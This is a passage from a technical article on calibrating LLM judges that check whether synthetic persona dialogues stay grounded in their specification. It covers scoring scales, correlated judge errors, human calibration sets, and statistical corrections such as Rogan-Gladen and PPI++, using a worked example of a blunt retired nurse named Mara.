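Both averages fall in the target range, but the second Mara gushes twice. Her very blunt sentences offset the gushing ones in the average, although a reader would notice the lapse.

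Errors in opposite directions can cancel out even more completely. When GPT-4o wrote essays as someone "neither emotionally stable nor neurotic", its sentences had an average score of 3.41, within the middle range of 2.33 to 3.67, but only 9% of the individual sentences scored in that range.

For most texts, though, the two approaches agree. Across the models and personas, atomic accuracy correlated at 0.91 with accuracy based on a single score for the whole text. Internal consistency correlated at only 0.40 with whole-text accuracy, so sentence scores add the most information about consistency.

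People also compared 250 pairs of sentences with different GPT-4o scores. The rank correlation between their choices and GPT-4o's was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait. This supports the order of the scores but not the cut-offs between ranges.

Sentence scoring can be too strict as well. In the paper's main example, a writer who is "neither extrovert nor introvert" enjoys coffee with friends, then wants to be alone. This text gets an atomic accuracy of 0, although many people in the middle of that scale have days like this. Sentences can also be ambiguous out of context. For example, "Fine" could mean that Mara accepts a lunch date or that she refuses to discuss the missed visit.

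Not every sentence reveals a trait. Shin and colleagues excluded the sentences GPT-4o couldn't score, about 16% of those in its own essays. Ordinary dialogue would probably have more such sentences, because they chose tasks that bring out personality. A single line also can't show whether the sisters planned the birthday. A judge of Mara's call could rate her manner line by line, given the earlier lines as context, and rate topic and situation over the whole dialogue.

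### Five points, seven points, or yes and no?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six judges rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, judges agreed with people most on 0–5 and least on 0–10, but the best scale varied between tasks. On subjective tasks, judges' scores didn't convert consistently from one scale to another, so doubling a score out of 5 may not produce the score the judge would have given out of 10.

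A judge using a five-point scale may still give the same score to answers of different quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared judges' ratings with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two answers in 42.5%. Counting ties as correct raises its agreement with GPT-4 to 92.6%. Ties also accounted for much of PRISM's apparent lead over GPT-5.4 in the personality test.

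The scale for rating groundedness should depend on the attribute. Whether a speaker contradicts Mara's retirement is a yes-or-no question, so a finer scale would encourage the judge to grade something else. Bluntness comes in degrees, so a five-point scale could separate a curt but forgiving Mara from a gushing one, though it would need a description of each level.

### Reasons before or after the score?

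The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should explain its reasons before giving a score. The explanation can inform the score only if it comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent, although a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved on hard cases. By contrast, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that OLMo2-32B agreed with people more when it gave its score first, which also cut its output from about 150 tokens to 10.

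The first of these studies measured consistency, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. A developer could run the judge in both orders on dialogues with known answers and keep the order in which it catches more near misses.

### Quoted evidence and missing evidence

Requiring a judge to quote its evidence makes the verdict easier to check. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), which evaluates AI assistants, accepts some scores only after confirming that the lines the judge quoted appear in the record. The paper doesn't compare this method with judging without quotations, so it isn't evidence that the check improves accuracy.

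TRACE BENCH found a fault in its own method with the help of the evidence its judge cited. Each conversation originally began with a fixed opening written in the character's voice. After the first round, 28.6% of the judge's settled verdicts cited that opening, including 19.2% that relied on it entirely. The judge was crediting or blaming models for words they hadn't written. Synthetic dialogues carry the same risk if the judge sees an opening message that already states the topic and situation.

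An accurate quotation can still be poor evidence. For example, a judge could quote Mara's "do let me make the cake!" and call it blunt. A judge also has nothing to quote when a required event never happens.

TRACE BENCH calls scoring an attribute that the dialogue gives no evidence about "evaluation blindness". It examined 95 published role-play conversations with one model, M2, each 102 messages long. The conversations covered only 73.74% of the points in the characters' profiles. One had an average judge score of 99.5 although it covered just five of nine points. That score may have been fair for what the character said, but it couldn't show how M2 would have handled the other four points.

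The researchers then had a simulated user steer new conversations towards the untested points. M2 satisfied 97% of the points that came up in the original conversations, but only 83% when the simulated user brought up nearly all the points. Some of the difference may be because the simulated user deliberately tried to expose faults. Still, it evidently wasn't safe to count the untested points as passes.

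The benchmark marks each point as completed, failed or abandoned, where "abandoned" means the conversation couldn't test it naturally. Its judge agreed with the majority of seven people on 93% of 600 points. Across the benchmark, judges marked about 85% of points as completed, so a judge that always answered "completed" might have come within ten percentage points of 93%. The people could choose only "completed" or "failed", so the comparison didn't test whether the judge recognised when evidence was missing.

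### Treating the judge as an instrument

Small changes in a prompt can also affect the verdict. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes biases caused by the order of the criteria and the labels on the scores, and safety verdicts that change after minor rewording.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, study this with a method from exam design. An exam mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question, and item response theory estimates them separately. Here, the texts are the pupils and different versions of the judging prompt are the questions. The probability that text $j$ scores at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

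$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

The text's hidden quality is $\theta_j$. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring at least $k$, and $\alpha_p$ controls how sharply that chance rises with quality near the threshold. If $\alpha_p$ is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, a text of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4, and a text of quality 0 has a 27% chance.

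Choi and colleagues gave seven judges each prompt in its original form, with typing errors, with extra line breaks and with a few synonyms. They calculated how much the spread of hidden quality within each score varied between versions, and considered variation of up to 10% acceptable. They also calculated marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts:

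$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty in each estimate. The usual minimum is 0.7.

The groundedness items were yes-or-no questions about replies in TopicalChat, a collection of conversations based on supplied facts. All seven judges had barely acceptable marginal reliability, between 0.70 and 0.73. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick also met the standard for prompt variation, but at least four others did not, with variation between 17% and 30%.

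These reliabilities may be so similar mainly because the judges could only answer yes or no. For naturalness, coherence and engagingness, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised every judge's reliability to at least 0.90, while a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Choi and colleagues didn't try longer scales for groundedness.

More detailed instructions usually made judges less sensitive to wording. But for groundedness, adding step-by-step reasoning to those instructions lowered marginal reliability for six of the seven judges and left the other unchanged. GPT-4o's reliability fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

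On the hidden quality scale, the gap between a typical passed reply and a typical failed one was about 2.4 times as wide for judges as for human annotators. Choi and colleagues interpret this as judges exaggerating differences in quality. Some of the extra width may arise because ratings from four versions of one prompt agree more readily than ratings from different people.

The hidden quality is only quality as the judge rates it, so a judge that always mistakes Mara's gushing for bluntness could still have excellent marginal reliability.

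### When the judge changes

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had different models judge the same texts. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series on four labelled datasets. Of 18 comparisons between a model and the next size or release, only two showed a gain that remained significant after statistical correction. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%.

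The study could have missed small improvements, but a developer can't assume that a newer or larger judge is better for a given task. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets.

A replacement judge can also be stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A team that switched versions midway through a project would have seen scores fall sharply even if quality hadn't changed. The average scores of the twelve judges in the study spanned 219 points, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

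Rankings of systems can be much more stable than absolute scores. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Qwen and Gemini judges gave different absolute scores, but their average scores for each system had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Averages can hide disagreement about individual cases, and that disagreement is what matters when filtering dialogues.

It therefore helps to record the exact version of the judge and to rescore a fixed set of dialogues after any change. Sunkavalli could usually detect four of five version changes with 20 essays, but the smallest change required about 100. Developers should also report how they handle unreadable verdicts. In one of Yang, Hou and Yang's experiments, where two judges debated which of two answers was better, the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. They hadn't saved the original outputs, so they couldn't tell how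 much of the apparent benefit came from the debate. Recording unreadable verdicts as passes in a groundedness check would likewise inflate the pass rate.

### Why more judges may not help

Suppose a judge is right about 80% of dialogues. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority would be right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

A majority vote among three judges helps when one judge gets a dialogue wrong and the other two get it right. But if one judge passes the near miss because it mistakes gushing for ordinary sisterly warmth, the other two may pass it for the same reason, and the majority verdict will also be wrong.

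Yang, Hou and Yang model correlated errors by letting the probability of a correct verdict, $q$, vary between cases. When the correlation is high, $q$ is close to 1 for most cases and close to 0 for the rest, so extra votes seldom change the outcome. By their formula, an error correlation of 0.7 would reduce the majority's accuracy in the example from 89.6% to 80.5%, hardly better than one judge.

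Repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset, and those from MiniMax judges 0.66 to 0.71. Across all the repeated-vote panels, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points on two datasets, while predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.8 and 0.4. The smallest Qwen3 provides weaker evidence of correlation. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but independent votes from a judge that is usually wrong would make the majority less accurate.

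Mixing model families didn't make the judges' errors independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch included Jev, which returns probabilities for fixed answers without writing text. On Jev's most confident mistakes, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters had also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the "mistakes" are debatable. Still, none of the combined panels clearly beat the best single judge.

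Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets with graded scores. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A mixed panel can reduce the effect of one judge's preference for its own model family, but it can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

### Checks that need no judge

Some features of a persona can be counted. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) defined eight simulated customers by how often they should hedge, ask questions, use polite phrases and so on, with each rate set to none, low, medium or high. A program then counted these features in the conversations. For each feature, a rank correlation measures how closely the order of the personas by actual use matches their order by prescribed rate. It is 1 if the order is exactly right and 0 if there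 is no relationship.

Claude Opus 5's average correlation rose from 0.24 with ordinary persona descriptions to 0.63 with prescribed rates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 0.02. Counting features this way gives the same result every time and shows which feature went wrong. But the correlation only checks whether the characters rank in the right order, so it could still be perfect for message length if every character talked three times as much as intended.

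A second measure compares short sequences of letters to test whether conversations by the same persona resemble each other more than they resemble conversations by other personas. It did no better than chance on personas defined by what they leave out, such as a busy multitasker. The same might be true for Mara, since she uses few words. The measure also worked better on longer conversations, and terse characters tend to produce short ones.

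Simple counts would still separate two of her three replies:

| Mara's reply | Words | Exclamation marks | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 7 | 0 | Nothing |
| Contradiction | 7 | 0 | She is working although she has retired |
| Near miss | 37 | 2 | She gushes |

The near miss stands out immediately, but the contradiction has the same counts as the grounded reply. Counting can't show whether the facts are right, whether a curt Mara has forgiven her sister too readily, or whether a style sounds natural. Konnelly and colleagues found that some models met their politeness targets by repeating phrases such as "Thank you so much!"

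### A judging prompt for Mara's call

The following prompt is an illustration and has not been validated. It contains one question per call and a request for quotations before the verdict. It includes no sample verdicts because a set of mostly passes can make a judge lenient.

> Read the specification and the whole dialogue, then answer the question below. The dialogue may or may not fit the specification. First, copy word for word any lines that help answer the question, including lines that support different answers. If there are none, write "none". Then explain briefly what the evidence shows. Finally, choose one verdict: **fits**, **conflicts** or **not expressed**. Choose "not expressed" if the dialogue gives no evidence either way, unless the note with the question gives a different rule. Don't treat a claim as true just because a speaker quotes or disputes it. Ignore fluency, length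 and entertainment value unless the question asks about them.

Each call would add one row of this table:

| Question | Note |
|---|---|
| Is the dialogue consistent with Mara being 58? | She doesn't need to mention her age. |
| Is it consistent with her being a retired nurse? | She doesn't need to mention her career. |
| Is Mara blunt? | A neutral manner conflicts. Use "not expressed" only if she says too little to judge. |
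| Is Mara sparing with words? | Judge her usual turns, not one long reply. Use "not expressed" only if she says too little to judge. |
| Is the dialogue consistent with the sister having missed a visit? | It conflicts if Mara is the one who missed it. |
| Does Mara phone her sister to plan their mother's birthday? | If they never discuss plans for the birthday, choose "conflicts". |

A first test could extend each of the three replies into a full call and add a fourth call in which the sisters discuss only the weather. The judge should fail the contradiction on her career, the near miss on her manner, and the weather call on the birthday. It should find no conflicts in the grounded call, and it should not lose marks for answering "not expressed" about her age.

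## What human calibration is needed, and how is a judge's score corrected?

Correcting a judge's pass rate requires a calibration set of dialogues labelled by both human raters and the judge. The set must include enough ungrounded dialogues to show how often the judge passes them. Each generator needs its own set, because a judge may miss more of one generator's failures than another's. Even then, the judge can add little. In one realistic example, its verdicts on 5,000 dialogues add about as much information as 100 extra human labels.

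### The protocol

1. Write the criteria. Give each attribute its own pass-or-fail question, with a rule for attributes that never come up and a rule for turning verdicts on lines into a verdict on the dialogue.
2. Train the raters on practice dialogues. Hide the judge's verdicts and the generator's name from them.
3. Have at least two raters label each dialogue independently, and measure their agreement on each attribute.
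4. Draw the calibration set at random from each generator's dialogues, and have the raters label every attribute.
5. Add dialogues with wrong specifications and dialogues with planted errors, and keep their results separate.
6. Run the judge on the whole set and estimate its sensitivity and specificity for each attribute and generator.
7. Correct the judge's pass rate and report it with an interval.
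8. Repeat the calibration when the judge, the prompt or the generator changes.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed much of the first half of this protocol. They had models play characters from stories, and a judge graded, among other things, whether the characters' interview answers violated their personas. The three annotators were the researchers themselves. They tried out the instructions on 20 items of each kind before freezing the instructions, and they never saw the judge's output. When they labelled characters' actions, they saw those produced with and without a persona in shuffled order, with nothing to show which were which.

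Hiding the judge's verdict from human raters matters because raters who see it tend to agree with it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges as a fault that its own labelling form displayed the verdict.

If a dialogue passes only when every attribute passes, the overall verdict needs its own calibration. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 on each of six attributes and independent errors would pass only 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of fully grounded dialogues.

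A new generator requires new human labels, but a new judge or prompt doesn't, because the new judge can rate the dialogues that people have already labelled. Small differences in ratings after a change of prompt may be noise. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), rerunning a judge with identical instructions changed 5.5% of its labels, and one rewording of the instructions changed fewer.

### From the pass rate to the true rate

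Let $\theta$ be the share of dialogues that are truly grounded, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the grounded dialogues and wrongly passes a share $1-q_0$ of the ungrounded ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + 1 - q_0$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

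Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

The same judge score can correspond to different true pass rates, depending on the judge's specificity. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 passes 90% of a generator's dialogues. If its specificity is 0.50, the true pass rate is (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.48, or 83%. If its specificity is 0.30, the true pass rate is 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%.

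Lee and colleagues show that the raw pass rate overstates the true rate $\theta$ when $\theta$ is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and understates it when $\theta$ is above that point. For the judge with a specificity of 0.50, the crossover is at 96%, so its pass rate is too high for any generator that is less than 96% grounded.

The correction applies to the collection as a whole and doesn't identify which dialogues are bad. With a specificity of 0.50, the judge in the example wrongly passes half of the 16.7% of dialogues that are ungrounded. If the developer discards every dialogue the judge fails, about 9% of the remaining dialogues will still be ungrounded.

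Correcting scores from 1 to 5 takes more than two error rates. Lee and colleagues extend the method with a table showing how often the judge gives each score to dialogues of each true score. A five-point scale requires estimating 20 separate rates, with enough examples of each true score. In their simulation with six categories, a judge that favoured middling scores put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that should have held 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. They suggest merging categories when some scores are rare, and the simplest merger is into pass and fail.

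The calibration also has to match the statistic being reported. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted judges' scores until their average matched that of human ratings. When the paper then applied a cut-off to the adjusted scores to estimate the share of acceptable items, the estimate was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Similarly, a developer who calibrates a judge's average groundedness score can't assume that the share of dialogues scoring 4 or more is also right.

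### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from three estimates: the judge's pass rate, its specificity and its sensitivity. If the judge rates $n$ dialogues, and the calibration set contains $m_0$ ungrounded and $m_1$ grounded ones, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

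The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add roughly one success and one failure to each count, which makes the interval more accurate for small samples. They also cut off values below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the judge rates 5,000 dialogues and passes 90%, and human raters label 200 random dialogues from the same generator, finding 167 grounded and 33 ungrounded. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.50, the corrected rate is 83%, with an interval from 76% to 91%. Rating more dialogues with the judge would barely narrow the interval, because about two-thirds of the variance comes from the 33 ungrounded dialogues.

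Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration items. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

They also give an example in which about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is exactly zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes much of it. The judge in the example above would need roughly 330 calibration dialogues, half of each kind, for an interval that narrow.

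The correction divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$, so it multiplies any error in the pass rate by $1/J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes grounded and ungrounded dialogues equally often. With a $J$ of 0.48, an error of one percentage point becomes about two. At the error rates typical of the programming-feedback judges described earlier, $J$ is about 0.21 and the same error becomes nearly five points.

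### Is the judge worth using at all?

A developer who has 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report the share that raters passed. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge's corrected score would be more precise than that share. For a generator whose output is grounded 95% of the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be about 0.96 or higher. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

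Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that raters passed, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the same sample, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is its pass rate on the larger collection. Suppose raters passed 83% of the sample, and the judge passed 88% of the sample but 90% of the collection. The sample was then probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should rise a little. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is, and would be about 0.74 here, giving an estimate of 84.5%. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate is the raters' pass rate on the sample.

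These are the approximate 95% margins for the example with 200 random labels and 5,000 judged dialogues:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.2 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±7.2 |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 |

Matching the precision of PPI++ with human labels alone would take about 304 labels, so with the judge, raters label about 100 fewer dialogues. The reduction is smaller with a weaker judge. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in people's ratings, and using them could have narrowed the uncertainty by only about 4%.

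An advantage of correcting by sensitivity and specificity is that the calibration set doesn't need the same share of failures as the collection. With PPI++, the shares must match unless the developer weights the labels. If a generator's output is 95% grounded one month and 85% the next, the old calibration set can still correct the new pass rate, provided the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates. Those rates may change if the new failures are subtler than the old ones.

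### Finding enough failures

A random sample of 200 dialogues from a generator with a 5% failure rate contains about 10 failures. If the judge catches five, its estimated specificity is 0.50, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.16.$$

The specificity is 0.34 one standard error below the estimate and 0.66 one standard error above it. If the judge passes 90% of a new batch, the corrected pass rate is 75% with the lower figure and 87.5% with the higher. Even a judge that caught all 10 failures could have a true specificity of 0.74, because a judge with that specificity has about a 5% chance of catching all 10.

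With fewer failures, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one dataset from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 dialogues of each kind and then dividing the remaining labels according to

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

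For a generator that is 95% grounded and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.50, the rule gives about 37 ungrounded dialogues and 163 grounded ones. It assumes that both error rates are small, so it is only a rough guide for this judge. Finding 37 ungrounded dialogues by random sampling would require reading about 740 dialogues.

Labelling every dialogue that the judge failed and only a sample of those it passed finds failures quickly, but it makes the judge look much better than it is unless the labels are weighted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dialogues are ungrounded, and the judge fails 25 of them along with 19 good ones. Raters label all 44 dialogues it failed and a random 156 of the 956 it passed. They will find the 25 ungrounded dialogues that the judge caught but only about four of the 25 it missed, so its specificity (the share of ungrounded dialogues it fails) will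 appear to be 25 out of 29, or 86%. Each labelled pass represents about six passes, so weighting counts the four missed dialogues as about 25 and returns the estimate to about 50%.

In ANIMASK, half of the interview answers that people checked came from the lowest quarter of the judge's grades, because Zhang and colleagues reasoned that agreement on perfect answers is uninformative. Oversampling low grades makes the test more demanding, but the agreement figures apply to that sample and not to a typical set of answers.

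A developer can plant as many errors as they want, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as the earlier test with persona descriptions suggested. If the judge caught only half of the natural failures but the developer used that test's best specificity, 0.92, a 90% pass rate would be corrected to 91% when it should be 83%. Planted errors are better for finding out what a judge can't detect. If it misses an obvious contradiction about Mara's retirement, the developer can reject it without further testing.

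When labels are scarce, ruling out implausible error rates can also help. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) search for the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the human and judge labels most probable. They restrict sensitivity and specificity to ranges calculated from the calibration set. If the judge caught five of 10 failures in that set, its specificity would have to lie between about 0.34 and 0.66. The ranges narrow as the calibration set grows.

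On collections of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Estimating the rates separately for items grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels, but the estimates are somewhat biased because each range has about a 25% chance of missing the true value.

Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, the corrected rate is more sensitive to errors in the judge's assumed sensitivity (how often it accepts good items) than in its assumed specificity (how often it rejects bad ones). For the generator that is 95% grounded, overestimating specificity by 10 points changes the corrected rate by about one point, while underestimating sensitivity by one point changes it by two. A developer who needs only the overall rate should therefore measure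 sensitivity carefully as well. Specificity matters more when the judge is used to select which dialogues to keep.

### When the judge treats generators differently

Suppose two generators both produce grounded dialogues 80% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 for both, but generator A's near misses are harder to spot, so its specificity is 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
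|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Raw pass rate | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.45 | 87.0% | 73.0% |
| Corrected with each generator's own specificity | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A shared calibration can make a comparison less accurate than no calibration. A's raw pass rate is six points higher. Correcting both rates with the average specificity widens this false gap to 14 points, because the correction divides the difference by a $J$ of 0.43.

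Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this happening with real data. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
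|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts and the shared correction both favored the wrong model with high confidence. Correcting each model separately avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++, which also used separate labels for each model, identified the right model but overstated its lead.

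Fiedler recommends checking $J$ for each generator, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a comparison. In the biology test, the first judge's $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a clear warning against a shared calibration. Passing the check is not enough, however, when two generators are close in accuracy. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, which seemed to allow a shared calibration. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero.

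Measuring how differently the judge treats two generators requires labels for both, so sharing a calibration set saves much less labelling. Fiedler suggests reusing the set only after finding that the judge treats those generators alike.

Even after correction, the data may not show which of two conditions scores higher. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores for two experimental conditions separately, obtained an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for their difference, and did not base a headline claim on it. A report comparing dialogue generators should give the same kind of interval, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each generator and the number of labels used to estimate them.

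### What should a judge have to pass?

Researchers often set a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough to use. In ANIMASK, a judge passed if it agreed with the majority of the three annotators at least as much as the annotators agreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues applied this rule to eight judgments, and all eight passed. Of these, the closest to groundedness was whether an interview answer violated the persona. For that judgment, chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 between the judge and the majority and 0.44 among the annotators.

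A judge can satisfy this rule while being less accurate than every rater, because a majority of raters makes fewer mistakes than one person. In the earlier example, raters are each right 84% of the time, make independent errors and agree with one another 73% of the time. The majority of three such raters is right 93% of the time, so a judge would need to be right only 77% of the time to agree with the majority in 73% of cases.

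The standard for the judge also drops when the annotators disagree with each other. Agreement on how a story had ended was 0.29, both among the annotators and between the judge and their majority. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply their rule to this judgment, but if they had, a judge could have passed with very poor agreement.

An overall pass can also hide differences between generators. One task was to label how forcefully a character acted once its persona was removed. The judge's agreement with the majority was 0.66 overall, but it ranged from 0.47 for characters played by Gemini to 0.91 for those played by Claude. With only about 25 actions per model, some of that variation is probably due to chance.

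*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs only a modest set of labelled examples, but the same people must label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly samples items that have several human labels each and replaces one human label per item with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within these mixed sets of labels isn't meaningfully lower than within all-human sets. Both sets are the same size, so the judge doesn't benefit from being compared with a majority. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups.

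A measure of agreement that corrects for chance is safer than raw agreement, because a judge that passes every dialogue could easily qualify on raw agreement when nearly all of them are grounded.

Dialogues with known outcomes test error detection more directly. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-Eval*, generated 500 tutoring dialogues in which half of the tutor's responses deliberately broke a rule, such as the rule against revealing the solution. Three experts checked 100 of the dialogues and found only 0.85% of the items faulty. The judge was right in 84.4% of its 3,145 verdicts. Its accuracy ranged from 72% on whether the tutor adapted its explanations to 100% on one rule about emotional intelligence, which is a good reason to calibrate each attribute separately.

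This judge was strict, with 2.36 wrong rejections for every wrong acceptance. If half of its verdicts concerned violations, its sensitivity was about 78% and its specificity about 91%. When Mussabayev and colleagues used it to assess real tutors, it scored the best one at 82%. Correcting that score would give about 106%, which is impossible. The mix of rules may have been different, or the judge may have been less strict with real tutors than with the test dialogues, so error rates from constructed dialogues don't necessarily apply to natural ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote and judged the test dialogues, so they may also have suited this judge.

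For groundedness, a sensible rule would set a minimum specificity for each attribute and require the lower end of the interval around the judge's measured specificity to exceed that minimum. The right minimum depends on how the judge will be used. A judge that passes half of the near misses could help estimate a pass rate, but it would be a poor filter.

### When raters disagree

The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so raters' mistakes distort it, especially when failures are rare. Suppose 95% of dialogues are grounded, and a rater mislabels 3% of the grounded dialogues and 3% of the ungrounded ones. The rater will fail 7.7% of all dialogues, and more than a third of those will be grounded. If a judge's true specificity is 0.50, its measured specificity will be about 0.32, because it correctly passes most of the dialogues that the rater failed by mistake.

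*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove this distortion when the raters' error rates are known. Dialogues with planted errors could help estimate those rates. But the method assumes that the rater and the judge make mistakes independently. If both tend to mistake Mara's gushing for sisterly warmth, the judge will look better than it is, and the correction won't reveal this.

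Other disagreements, such as the one described earlier over whether Mara may soften at her sister's bad news, aren't mistakes. The first check is whether the criteria or the specification could settle the question. Specifying that Mara stays blunt even when sympathetic would settle it for future dialogues, but applying that rule to dialogues already written without it would be unfair.

If reasonable raters still disagree, the developer has to decide what the true rate means. Suppose three raters label 100 dialogues. All three pass 70, two pass another 20, and nobody passes the last 10. A majority rule gives a true rate of 90%, unanimity gives 70%, and the average share of raters who pass a dialogue is 83%. Any of these can be a reasonable target, but the developer should choose one before seeing the judge's results. Leaving out the 20 disputed dialogues would probably make the judge look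 more accurate, since they are likely to be the hardest to rate.

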